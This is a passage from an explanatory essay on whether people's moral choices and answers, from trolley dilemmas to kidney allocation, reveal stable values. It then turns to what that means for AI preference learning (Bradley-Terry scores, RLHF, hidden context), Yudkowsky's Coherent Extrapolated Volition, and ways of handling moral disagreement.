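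A further experiment supports this suspicion. Fifteen people went through the full procedure, including the meeting and the sample shock, but knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much money as people in the real task. A difference of about £3 could have gone undetected in groups this small, but not one of £11. The detail and format of the task therefore seem to have mattered more than whether anyone would really be hurt or paid.

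### Three reasons for a gap

If Tom says he wouldn't redirect the shock to the single mouse, but presses the button when he is standing in front of the cages, he may have mispredicted himself. The hypothetical group in the mouse study were asked whether they *would* press the button, so they were making a forecast, and Tom could get that wrong without being confused about right and wrong. Colman and colleagues cite the economist George Loewenstein's "hot–cold empathy gap", which is calm people's difficulty in foreseeing what they will want when they are emotional. Or Tom may have guessed correctly that he would press the button, but given the answer he thought would make him look kinder. Bostyn and colleagues mention this possibility too.

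Tom may also judge one act right and do another. To find out, researchers have to ask people what is right and also record what they do. The mouse study did not ask this about the real choice, but Colman and colleagues did both with the orphans' meals. In one version, participants clicked a switch. In another, modelled on the footbridge case, they dragged a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat. More people judged the sacrifice permissible in the switch version, but the researchers found no significant difference in how many people carried it out, though the study may have missed a small one. People's judgments were related to their behaviour, but the experiment shows that someone can think an act impermissible and do it anyway.

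The remaining possibility is that the real case differs from the hypothetical one. Tom's questionnaire was about killing people, while the cages held mice that would survive. Even when the story matches the real situation closely, the real one has details the story leaves out. For example, some of Bostyn's participants spared the person sitting alone because the other two had each other for company. If Tom responds to a detail like this, his answer and his act don't conflict, because he is responding to two different situations.

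These explanations imply different remedies. A more vivid description would give Tom more of the facts and might help him predict what he would do, but it wouldn't necessarily make him do what he thinks is right.

### Which is the better evidence of values?

People sometimes fail to live up to their values, so their actions don't fully reveal what they value. Someone who says he would give up £20 to spare a stranger pain loses nothing by saying so, which is a reason to give weight to what people did when they had real money in front of them. They kept most of it, but that shows only that they wanted it more at that moment. Some of them may have thought they were doing wrong and wished they were more generous.

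People can also have different motives for the same act, just as they can for the same answer. A contributor to The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* compares sacrificial choices to choosing between a house and an apartment. People who live in apartments aren't all committed to a principle of "apartmentness". Someone who redirects a shock may want to reduce the total pain, or may just find it hard to stand still while a timer runs down.

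But sometimes the act is the better guide to what a person values. If Tom presses the button, learns exactly what it did and says that he would press it again, his earlier refusal probably came from a failure to imagine the situation. If he says that he panicked and still thinks it was wrong, his earlier answer is closer to what he values. Most of the students who had disapproved of sacrifice in the questionnaire pressed the button anyway, but they felt more doubt and discomfort than the others. This suggests that the reluctance they had reported a week or two earlier was still there when they acted against it. It doesn't prove that they thought they had acted wrongly, since people can feel terrible about doing what they believe is right.

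## Learning values from answers that vary

If Tom told a friend that he pressed the button in a panic, the friend would know not to treat the act as a sign of what he values. A computer program that learns from his choices usually gets only a list of them, without explanations, and its designers have to decide how to turn that list into a measure of his values.

### From choices to scores

The usual method is to show people two options at a time, record which one they choose, and give each option a score that makes the recorded choices as likely as possible. The most common rule for linking scores to choices comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

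probability of choosing A over B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Put another way, the logarithm of the odds that a person chooses A is A's score minus B's.

Suppose two patients need the same kidney. Patient A would gain 25 years of life, supports two elderly relatives and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, supports one relative and has waited seven years. Ruth gives 0.08 points for each year of life gained, 0.3 for each relative and 0.15 for each year of waiting. A leads by 0.4 on life gained and 0.3 on relatives, and B leads by 0.3 on waiting, so A's score is 0.4 higher. The rule predicts that Ruth will choose A about 60 per cent of the time. In practice, the program starts with a long list of Ruth's choices and searches for the weights that best fit them.

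Companies use similar scores to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of replies, a program fits scores to their choices, and further training steers the chatbot towards high-scoring replies. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the Bradley-Terry rule as a common way to account for raters' noise and inconsistency.

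Under this rule, a person who answers inconsistently must be close to indifferent. Choosing A 60 per cent of the time implies a difference of 0.41 points, and choosing it 99 per cent of the time implies 4.6. This is often reasonable, but consistency doesn't always reflect how strongly a person feels. Nearly everyone offered $10 or $11 takes the $11 every time, so the rule would greatly overstate the value of the extra dollar. Tom wavers over the switch because he has two strong convictions that conflict, yet the rule would give him the same small difference as someone choosing between two similar pencils.

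### Towns that get the same score

When many people's answers are pooled and each person has answered a question only once, a program also can't tell whether the answers differ because people waver or because they disagree with each other. A well-known example is Moral Machine, the website that collected the trolley answers from 42 countries. Its main dilemmas show a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, and users choose which of two groups the car should spare. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) note in *Moral Change or Noise?* that other researchers have used Moral Machine data to develop algorithmic voting systems and to evaluate language models.

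Suppose 60 per cent of people in each of two towns say the car should swerve to save the larger group. In the divided town, 60 per cent always say yes and 40 per cent always say no. In the wavering town, each person has a 60 per cent chance of saying yes on any given day. A single survey gives both towns a score of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

Asking everyone twice would distinguish the two towns. In the divided town, everybody gives the same answer both times. In the wavering town, each person says yes twice with probability 0.6 × 0.6 and no twice with probability 0.4 × 0.4, so only 52 per cent of people repeat their answer.

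Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no analysis of one anonymous yes-or-no answer per person can tell such populations apart, however many people answer. They also consider people who have no view but must answer anyway. In an undecided town, 20 per cent of people might always say yes while the other 80 per cent toss a coin, which again produces 60 per cent yes.

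| | Divided town | Wavering town | Undecided town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in a single survey | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Bradley-Terry score | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Two different people disagree | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| One person gives two different answers | 0% | 48% | 40% |

The difference between the last two rows measures how much of the disagreement lasts. It is 48 points in the divided town, zero in the wavering town and 8 in the undecided town.

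However, repeated answers can't always identify the undecided. Suppose half the people in another town say yes 80 per cent of the time and the other half say yes 40 per cent of the time. This town would also get 60 per cent yes and 40 per cent changed answers, although everyone in it has some leaning. Saravanan and colleagues propose letting people abstain as well as asking them twice. Their proof assumes that undecided people will use this option and that remembering the first answer doesn't affect the second. If people repeat an answer because they remember it, a town whose people waver will look more divided than it is.

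The 14 per cent reversal rate on sacrificial dilemmas is far below the wavering town's 48 per cent, so people seem to disagree with each other more than they waver. But this comparison is fair only when a dilemma splits people about evenly. Almost everyone condemned the transplant surgeon. If each person had a 5 per cent chance of approving each time they were asked, 9.5 per cent would reverse (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), slightly more than the 8 per cent who did. A low reversal rate on a one-sided case is therefore poor evidence that the few dissenters really hold a different view.

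### Who should get the kidney?

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people some of the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants read about pairs of invented patients and chose which one should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that appeared every time. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients or their features to make the repeats harder to notice. They analysed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in a second, which used more complicated cases.

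Ruth's two patients come from the second study, which also listed each patient's weight and how many hours they could work after the transplant. About 63 per cent of answers favoured patient A. Participants departed from their own usual choice in 12 to 14 per cent of answers on the three pairs that divided people, and in less than 1 per cent on the three easy pairs. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

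These departures aren't directly comparable with the 14 per cent reversal rate, because a reversal compares two answers, and either could be the departure. On one pair, the answers split 53 to 47. A rough calculation from the published average and spread suggests that two answers to this pair would differ about 20 per cent of the time if they came from the same person, and 50 per cent of the time if they came from different people. The two figures would be equal in a wavering town, and the first would be zero in a divided town. Participants were therefore about three-fifths of the way from wavering to divided.

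Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the three contested pairs, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. On one pair, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. People were also less consistent when the weights estimated for them gave the two patients similar scores (the correlation between consistency and the gap in scores was 0.43). This supports the Bradley-Terry assumption that people waver over near-ties. Part of the correlation may be a product of the method, because the researchers estimated the weights partly from the same repeated answers.

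If people waver most over near-ties, their answers are least reliable on the questions that would teach a program the most. A program learns little from asking whether a patient who would gain 20 years should come before an otherwise similar patient who would gain none. To find out how many years of life Ruth would trade for one dependent relative, it has to ask her about pairs she can barely choose between. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated programs that pick the most informative question each time. When the simulated people were unstable or noisy, or used a kind of rule the program could not represent, this method was sometimes no better than picking questions at random, and sometimes worse. It could still work when these problems were small.

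Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often two models would choose the same patient. Models of the same person agreed about 80 per cent of the time, and models of different people about 74 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers fitted each same-person model to one session but each model in the comparison between people to all of a person's sessions. When they applied the one-session method to answers from a perfectly consistent artificial rule, the models agreed only 88 or 89 per cent of the time. More than half of the apparent disagreement between a person's sessions could therefore come from having too few answers to fit a good model.

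### When the weights seem to move

Keswani and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with eight facts about each patient and up to five sessions. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, they analysed the 404 who completed at least three sessions. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. Participants went against their usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. In one of the hardest pairs, the first patient had waited longer and had no criminal record, while the second had more dependents and would gain more years of life.

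The researchers also estimated how heavily each person weighed each fact in each session. Models of the same person tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, as we would expect if people's weights were changing, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

They then sorted the participants into four groups by splitting them at the median on two measures, the consistency of their repeated answers and the consistency of their fitted models.

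| | Models more consistent | Models less consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Answers more consistent | 147 people | 49 people |
| Answers less consistent | 55 people | 153 people |

The group sizes don't show how common instability is, because a median split labels about half of any sample unstable, even if everyone in it is almost perfectly consistent. The two large groups show only that people with inconsistent answers also tended to have inconsistent models.

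The groups did differ in how they seemed to decide. People with more consistent answers relied on fewer facts and gave more weight to their favourite one as the sessions went on. The 153 people who were inconsistent on both measures kept using many facts, and their estimated weights shifted a lot. Keswani and colleagues report a strong correlation (0.74) between the session number and the total shift in this group. That is weak evidence of a trend because the total adds up the changes from session to session, so it can't fall. Random answers would also make the estimated weights shift a lot.

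When the researchers trained a neural network with Bradley-Terry scores on each person separately, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 than for the 147 who were consistent on both measures. A language model trained on everyone's answers together had an error rate 5 points higher for the 153. Part of this difference is unavoidable. If Tom departs from his usual choice 20 per cent of the time, a program that always predicted his usual choice would still get 20 per cent of his answers wrong, and those errors wouldn't mean that it had learned the wrong values.

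The change in errors over time is more informative, because constant noise would make predictions equally bad in every session. For the 153 participants, errors grew with the number of questions since training in three of the four tests, and the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance, so the way they chose was probably changing.

The experiment can't show whether a program should follow such changes. Keswani and colleagues point out that people who rely on fewer facts over time may be getting tired, or may be working out what matters to them. Both could lead to identical choices, but the program should learn from people's early answers if they are tiring and from their late answers if their views are settling.

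### A duty or a bias?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a more general version of this problem. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which is everything that turns those values into actions, including skill, ignorance and bias. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from those values.

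Consider Ruth's refusal to push the man off the footbridge. Each row of the table explains it fully.

| What Ruth values | How she turns it into an answer |
|---|---|
| Saving lives, and not using anyone as a means | She reasons well |
| Saving lives, and nothing else | She has a bias against deliberate violence |
| Nothing | She gives fixed answers whatever she values |
| Losing lives, and using people as a means | She always does the opposite of what would serve her values |

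The last two rows are absurd, but a program can't rule them out just by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for simplicity measured as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, in any reasonable programming language. The explanation that Ruth values nothing only has to list her answers, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible explanation also has to specify which answers are mistakes and how large each bias is. The explanation that she always acts against her values is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only reverses both her values and how she acts on them.

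More data doesn't help either, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking Ruth the same question ten times can reveal a random slip, because she won't keep making it, but it can't distinguish a value from a bias that affects her the same way every time.

If Ruth refuses to push the man with a pole but would drop him through a trapdoor, most of us would suspect a bias, because we don't think using muscle matters morally. We bring that moral judgment to her answers. If she refuses both, a utilitarian may say she is biased against harming people as a means, and a defender of double effect will say she recognises a duty. They could agree about every choice she would ever make and still disagree about what she values.

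Asking Ruth about her choices doesn't solve the problem, because her answers are also behaviour, and a program needs some reason to give them more weight than what she does. We can reasonably assume that people's calm statements about their own mistakes are usually informative, but this is still an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative and think that people share many of them, since we often agree about when somebody has acted against their own interests. Their theorem shows that a program needs such assumptions, but it doesn't show that good ones are hard to find.

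The Bradley-Terry rule already assumes that errors are random and most likely near a tie, so a steady refusal can only count as a strong preference. A designer who uses the rule to learn from Ruth's answers has therefore classed her refusal as a value, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice.

### What pooled scores leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but isn't available to the program, such as who is answering, their mood and how they understood the instructions. A program that fits one score to each option has to combine all these influences, and the way it combines them can lose information about how much people care.

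Suppose a new rule for allocating kidneys would make 60 people in every 100 better off by 1 unit each and the other 40 worse off by 3 units each. If everyone compares it with the present rule, 60 per cent will choose the new one, and its score will be 0.41 higher. But people would be worse off by an average of 0.6 units (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6). Asking everyone again wouldn't reveal this, because people who lose 3 units will say no just as consistently as people who lose 1.

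Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This saves most users a little time but may leave poorer students unaware of how they could afford college.

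Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of options by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The Bradley-Terry method does recover it in some cases, for example when the hidden influences on people's judgments vary in the same way, and independently, for every option. That condition is plausible when the influences are many small distractions, but not when a rule helps one group and hurts another. The average is also not always the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences, and averaging also requires us to compare one person's gain with another's loss.

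With three or more options, the pooled scores can rank one option first although most people prefer another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if people compare every pair equally often, the scores rank options by their average win rate against the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Suppose 60 people in 100 prefer rule X to Y and Y to Z, while the other 40 prefer Y to Z and Z to X. X beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time. Y beats X only 40 per cent of the time but always beats Z, so it averages 70 per cent. The program therefore ranks Y first, although most people prefer X. The 60 could put X first by pretending to prefer Z to Y, which would cut Y's average to 40 per cent.

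As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that hidden context may matter, so designers can look at that option more closely. But a range learned from the same anonymous answers still doesn't show whether people in the town disagree with each other or individuals change their own answers.

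### Asking again, modelling people separately and asking why

Repeating questions is the best-supported remedy for random noise. This needn't double the cost of a survey, because researchers can repeat only a small sample of the questions, preferably the contested ones. Saravanan and colleagues simulated populations that each called for one of three responses: averaging out noise, treating people separately, or asking for more information. Single answers identified the right response little better than chance. Answers from surveys with both repeated questions and an option to abstain identified it reliably, though the simulated people behaved exactly as the theory assumed.

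Only 132 of the 1,227 attentive participants in Keswani and colleagues' study finished all five sessions, and those who stayed may have been more careful than those who left. Some datasets don't record who gave which answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that adjusts training according to how consistent annotators are, but one of its two datasets didn't identify the annotators, so the researchers had to group answers by their position in the file.

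Giving less weight to inconsistent people also risks discounting careful answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that designers should check whether answers express preferences at all before combining them. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The choice of annotators therefore matters a great deal, but the flips don't show that the new verdicts were better. In the kidney studies, people took longer over their unstable answers, and less consistent people tended to consider more facts about the patients. A filter for inconsistency could therefore remove people who take a hard choice seriously along with those who click at random.

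Consistent answers can mislead researchers too. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who judge which reply is more "helpful". One may take the word to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Each could give the same answers every week, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values even though they were answering different questions. To detect this, researchers have to find out how people understood the question.

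Training a separate model for each person avoids averaging Ruth's answers with Tom's. In Keswani and colleagues' study, the separate models predicted people's choices better than the pooled language model did. But the separate models had an advantage, because they trained on 80 per cent of each person's answers and the pooled model trained on only half. A separate model also needs many answers from one person, and *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that platforms may find these hard to collect even when they have plenty of comparisons overall.

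Designers might instead sort people into a few groups and fit a model to each, but pairwise choices can also provide too little information for this. Suppose half of the people rank four patients A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. If the data don't show which answers came from the same person, a population split between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D would produce the same pairwise choices. *MoPLEx* (2026) uses the first pair of rankings to show that full rankings of four options can identify groups that pairwise choices can't. With at least five options, however, a program can in theory almost always recover two groups if people compare every pair, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026).

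Separate models for each person suit a personal assistant, which can treat Ruth and Tom differently. They are less useful to a hospital deciding who gets its only available kidney, because it needs a single rule. The hospital would still have to combine the models, and would again face the problems of majorities and of how strongly people hold their views.

Of these remedies, only asking for reasons gives direct evidence of whether a refusal reflects a duty or a bias. A designer can discard Tom's first answer if he says he missed the line about the side track, but has a reason to follow his second if he says an argument changed his mind. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting explanations because they couldn't tell from choices alone why participants had changed their answers.

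People's explanations are imperfect evidence, though. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each fact about the patients had influenced them. The mismatch between these ratings and the weights estimated from their choices was largest among people with the most consistent answers, although the difference was only borderline significant. These people seem to have relied on a few facts while reporting that many mattered. Someone who says that waiting time is important but never lets it affect her choice may be overstating how much she cares about it or neglecting something she values. A designer could show her the mismatch and ask whether she wants to change her choices or her account of them.

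## Would reflection bring people to agree?

A designer who shows Ruth a mismatch between her choices and her reasons is asking her to reflect, and her second answer may be a better guide to her values than her first. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) took this idea much further, proposing that a very powerful AI should predict what humanity would want after far more learning and reflection than anyone has had time for, and then act on the result. This kind of prediction is called extrapolation. If it showed that Ruth, Tom and everyone else would reach the same view of the switch, their present disagreement would matter much less. Otherwise, the AI's designers would need a way to deal with the remaining disagreement.

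### What we would want if we knew more

Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this kind of wanting Fred's volition. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder.

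Yudkowsky defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as what we would want if we knew more, could think faster, had the characters we wish we had, and had matured further together. The last condition matters because people change one another's minds. An AI that predicted how each person would develop alone would miss much of how moral views form. People's wishes about their own desires count too, so the AI should ignore a desire that a person would not want it to act on.

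Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where extrapolation doesn't lead to one predictable answer. If Tom would end up approving of the switch in 60 per cent of the ways his life might go, and rejecting it in the other 40, his volition about the switch has a wide spread. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as in someone who would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would accept the truth about the boxes at once, but he might need years of education to accept other conclusions and find the most distant ones incomprehensible.

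The AI would act where many people's volitions are clear, predictable and in strong agreement, and no strong disagreement counters them. This differs from a majority vote, because a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity could lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if each side's share were multiplied by how much it cared, a minority that cared seven times as much would win by 70 to 60. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where the outcome depends on decisions humanity has not yet made, it should leave the options open. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should shut down safely rather than guess.

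Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky had doubts about them. He worried that demanding so much agreement would make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first design with a better one. He came to see the rules as possible features of a good future that people might choose, not necessarily as part of the AI's starting instructions. He also thought reflection was unlikely to reveal one moral theory for everyone. His proposal therefore allows for lasting disagreement, but the AI can do less as disagreement increases.

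### If a gene shifts the answer

Marsh and colleagues' study of the serotonin transporter gene illustrates the difficulty, though its evidence is weak. In Scientific American's *A Moral Gene?*, Marsh suggests that the way people reach moral intuitions may be "just different for different people, in ways that are very deeply rooted". If she is right, and people with two long copies of the gene are more willing to accept a death as a side effect than people with two short copies, an AI that extrapolated their values would have to start from somebody's dispositions. It could not determine from the facts of a trolley dilemma which group's dispositions were correct.

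On Yudkowsky's account, the AI would start with each person's dispositions and determine whether that person would want to keep them. But people's dispositions influence whether they want to keep them. Someone who is strongly averse to harming people may think those who lack this aversion are callous, and be glad to have it. Someone who lacks it may see it as squeamishness that leads to more deaths, so both could reflect carefully and decide to stay the same.

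Asking people whether they approve of a change after it has been made wouldn't settle the matter either. If the AI predicted how a reluctant person would think with a weaker aversion to harm, the altered person might be grateful for the change. But a willing person given a stronger aversion might be just as grateful. Fred's hatred is an easier case because he already wishes he were free of it.

The result could also depend on how common each disposition is when someone switches on the AI. If reluctant people made up 10 per cent of humanity in one century and 60 per cent in another, the AI might act differently even though nobody had discovered a new argument. Election results also depend on who is voting at the time, but voters can reverse them a few years later. People might be unable to reverse the effects of an AI that shaped the whole future, which is a good reason for Yudkowsky's advice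 to keep options open.

### Errors and starting points

The best argument for convergence is that people make mistakes about their own values. Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* describes Bob, whose views about abortion may rest on a false belief about what a fetus is aware of. Bob may also have formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness, and would change it if he understood consciousness. On this view, Bob's morality is a compact set of principles rather than a list of verdicts, so he can be wrong about what it implies. If people share those principles, as the arguments for psychological unity suggest, correcting their errors should bring their moral views closer together.

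But correcting errors will not remove a difference in principles, or in how much weight people give them. We can illustrate this by adding a third person, Nora, to the invented sum for the switch case. She has the same concern for each life as Ruth and Tom but a stronger aversion to killing. A positive leaning means the person approves of turning the trolley.

| | Aversion | Leaning in a gloomy mood | Leaning without the mood | Leaning if reflection halves the aversion |
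|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Tom | 3.9 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 2.05 |
| Nora | 5 | −1.3 | −1 | 1.5 |

With the mood removed, Tom agrees with Ruth, but Nora still doesn't. She joins them only if reflection weakens the aversion, as in the last column. Even then, the three have different values. If turning the trolley saved a net two lives instead of four, their leanings would be 0.5, 0.05 and −0.5, and Nora would disagree again. Reflection could therefore lead people to agree about extreme cases but still disagree about closer ones.

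Trolley cases are a hard test for the idea that disagreement comes from ignorance, because every reader is told who will die. A reader can misunderstand the story, but there are no further facts about the five workmen to discover. Disputes about abortion or punishment depend much more on facts, so learning might bring more agreement there.

Professional philosophers still disagree about trolley dilemmas after decades of debate. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 63 per cent of philosophers favoured turning the trolley in the switch case and 13 per cent opposed it. In the footbridge case, 22 per cent favoured pushing the man and 56 per cent opposed it. The rest gave other answers, such as being undecided. Someone who expects convergence may be right that many of these philosophers are still making mistakes, but they need evidence for this beyond the disagreement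 itself.

### Philosophers and the order of the cases

Defenders of philosophical method often reply to experiments on ordinary people by saying that philosophers, as experts, have more reliable intuitions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested this by giving professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same hypothetical cases in different orders. The cases concerned the difference between acting and failing to act, double effect, and moral luck, which is the idea that chance results can affect how much blame somebody deserves. The order influenced the philosophers' judgments about as much as the comparison groups'.

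The order of the cases also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is harder to excuse than a shift in their verdict on one case. Someone who has just read the footbridge case may judge the switch case differently because they have more to think about. But once people have read both cases, they have the same information, so the order should no longer matter.

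The order in which people read the cases could matter partly because they want to be consistent. Suppose Tom reads the footbridge case first. He condemns the push, concludes that it is wrong to kill one person to save five, and then condemns the switch too. If he had started with the switch, he might have approved of it, objected to the push, and adopted a different principle, double effect, to explain the difference.

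Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested whether pausing to think would reduce the effects of order and wording on people's judgments. They used a trolley case and a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, which describes the same outcomes as either lives saved or deaths. During a compulsory delay, they encouraged participants to consider "different variants of the scenario or different ways of describing the case". The delay didn't reduce either effect, and the philosophers were no less susceptible to them than a comparison group of other academics.

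According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, the order in which cases are presented affects moral philosophers' judgments even after researchers account for reflection, self-reported expertise and familiarity with the cases, and later studies have confirmed this effect. Training in philosophy therefore doesn't protect people from order effects, though many philosophers may still have a settled view that no ordering would reverse.

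An AI could also look for order effects and allow for them. It might predict whether Tom would approve of the switch after meeting the same arguments in each of thousands of different orders. If he approved after 95 per cent of them, the order would hardly matter. If he approved after 55 per cent, reflection alone wouldn't give him one answer, and whoever chose the order could determine which answer he reached. The experiments with philosophers make the second possibility more plausible, but they can't show how common it would be.

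### When a case conflicts with a principle

Reflection can change what people believe for at least several hours. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) asked 195 people online to judge six short stories. One group ended with a story about a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs, while the other ended with a story unrelated to morality. Everyone then rated how far they agreed that, when lives are at stake, "you should always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". About six hours later, 67 of them came back and rated the statement again.

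Among the 67, those who had read about the surgeon agreed with the statement less than the control group did. The gap was 0.79 standard deviations immediately after the stories and 0.59 later that day. The rating scale was a slider without numbers, so people could not easily repeat an answer from memory. The later gap therefore suggests that the story did more than put them in a bad mood for a few minutes. But with so few people, the 95 per cent confidence interval around that gap runs from about 0.1 to 1.1, which means much of the effect could have faded.

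The change made people's beliefs more consistent, because one exception is enough to refute a rule that says "always", and almost everyone thinks the surgeon should leave his patient alone. But a committed utilitarian can also be consistent by keeping the rule and concluding that the surgeon should operate. If some people revise their principles while others revise their verdicts, reflection will make each of them more coherent but may make them disagree more.

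Horne and colleagues also chose which case people would consider. A different story, in which refusing to kill one person dooms a million, might have weakened people's belief in a rule against killing. Thomson, too, changed her mind about the switch after considering a bystander who could turn the trolley on himself. The conclusions people reach by reflecting may depend on which cases they or others think of.

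New facts don't reliably bring people together either. In research cited by Horne and colleagues, people with opposing views of the death penalty tended to interpret evidence against their views as support for them, and became more polarised. Horne and colleagues suggest that people respond more readily to a conflict among their own beliefs than to outside evidence. If so, an AI that helped people reflect might achieve more by pointing out tensions among their beliefs than by supplying statistics.

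Discussion has produced more encouraging results. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had small groups in the United Kingdom consider social and political questions with the help of a language model. The model wrote statements designed to win the whole group's support and revised them after criticism. The groups were less divided afterwards. However, political questions often leave room for compromise, while trolley dilemmas offer only two choices. People can also support the same statement for different reasons.

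### Why a few minutes tell us so little

The reflection Yudkowsky has in mind involves far more than even the delay imposed on the philosophers. His Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, would need years of teaching before he could say how a safe AI should work, and by then he would have given up many of his old beliefs. He would also have had time to test his moral views by living with them and arguing about them with friends. Unlike the people in the experiments, he could learn that the order of the cases had swayed him and go back over them in another order.

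The experiments are therefore weak evidence that people would still disagree after ideal reflection, which nobody has ever observed. They provide no evidence that people would agree. When people get different results from a long calculation, we can test their methods on sums whose answers we know. We can't use the switch case to test methods of reflection in the same way, because we have no agreed answer to it.

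Moral history is the closest thing we have to a longer experiment. Yudkowsky points out that slavery once seemed normal, and that black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus within living memory. People evidently can abandon a moral view their whole society took for granted. But wars, laws and social pressure helped change people's attitudes, as well as argument. Defenders of slavery also held many false beliefs about the people they enslaved. Correcting those beliefs could change their views, whereas Nora's refusal to turn the trolley doesn't rest on a factual mistake.

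### What to do about disagreement that remains

One response is to act only on what people agree on. Ruth and Nora disagree about the switch, but both would want the trolley to have better brakes, so an AI that followed Yudkowsky's original rules could fit them without taking sides. If the brakes have already failed, though, an AI that needs broad agreement before it turns the trolley will do nothing, as Nora wants, and the five will die. Requiring more agreement for action than for restraint is sensible when a mistake could be permanent, but it favours people who oppose acting.

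Giving extra weight to strong, clear preferences has a drawback too. Tom has a weak preference because he finds both sides compelling, while someone who has never seen the other side may have a strong one. Yudkowsky can reply that the AI would measure the strength of preferences after extrapolation, when convictions based on ignorance would have weakened. Even then, the rule favours people who feel strongly over people who find the question difficult.

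Another response is to serve each person's own values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, note that there may be nothing wrong with a personal assistant that follows its owner's preferences, if it can significantly affect only the owner. But a system that could shape humanity's whole future should not depend on one person's whims. Systems that act for companies or democratic bodies fall between these extremes, and for them it seems natural to combine the preferences of the people with a stake in the decision.

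*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways for a language model to respond to people with different values. When asked about the switch, a model could set out the range of reasonable answers, or it could answer from a perspective that the user chooses. It could also give each answer as often as people in a particular population do. If 81 per cent of them approved of turning the trolley, the model would give that answer 81 per cent of the time.

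These methods work well for conversation because Ruth and Nora can each get a different reply. They are less helpful when a single decision affects everyone. Choosing an option at random, with odds proportional to its support, would give each side a chance, but a hospital that allocated a kidney this way could treat identical patients differently.

People who can't agree on the right answer may still agree on a fair way to choose one. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the main task is to find principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, not to discover the true moral theory. He considers looking for principles, such as human rights, that people already support for different reasons. He also discusses voting and Rawls's idea of having people choose principles without knowing what position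 they will occupy in society.

Trolley cases show why even fair procedures can be controversial. Suppose six people don't know which of them will be the one on the side track. Each has a five in six chance of surviving if the bystander turns the trolley, and a one in six chance if he doesn't. If they cared only about their own survival, they would all permit the turn, and by the same calculation they would permit the push. Nora could object that the procedure ignores what the agent does to the person who dies, which is what matters most to her.

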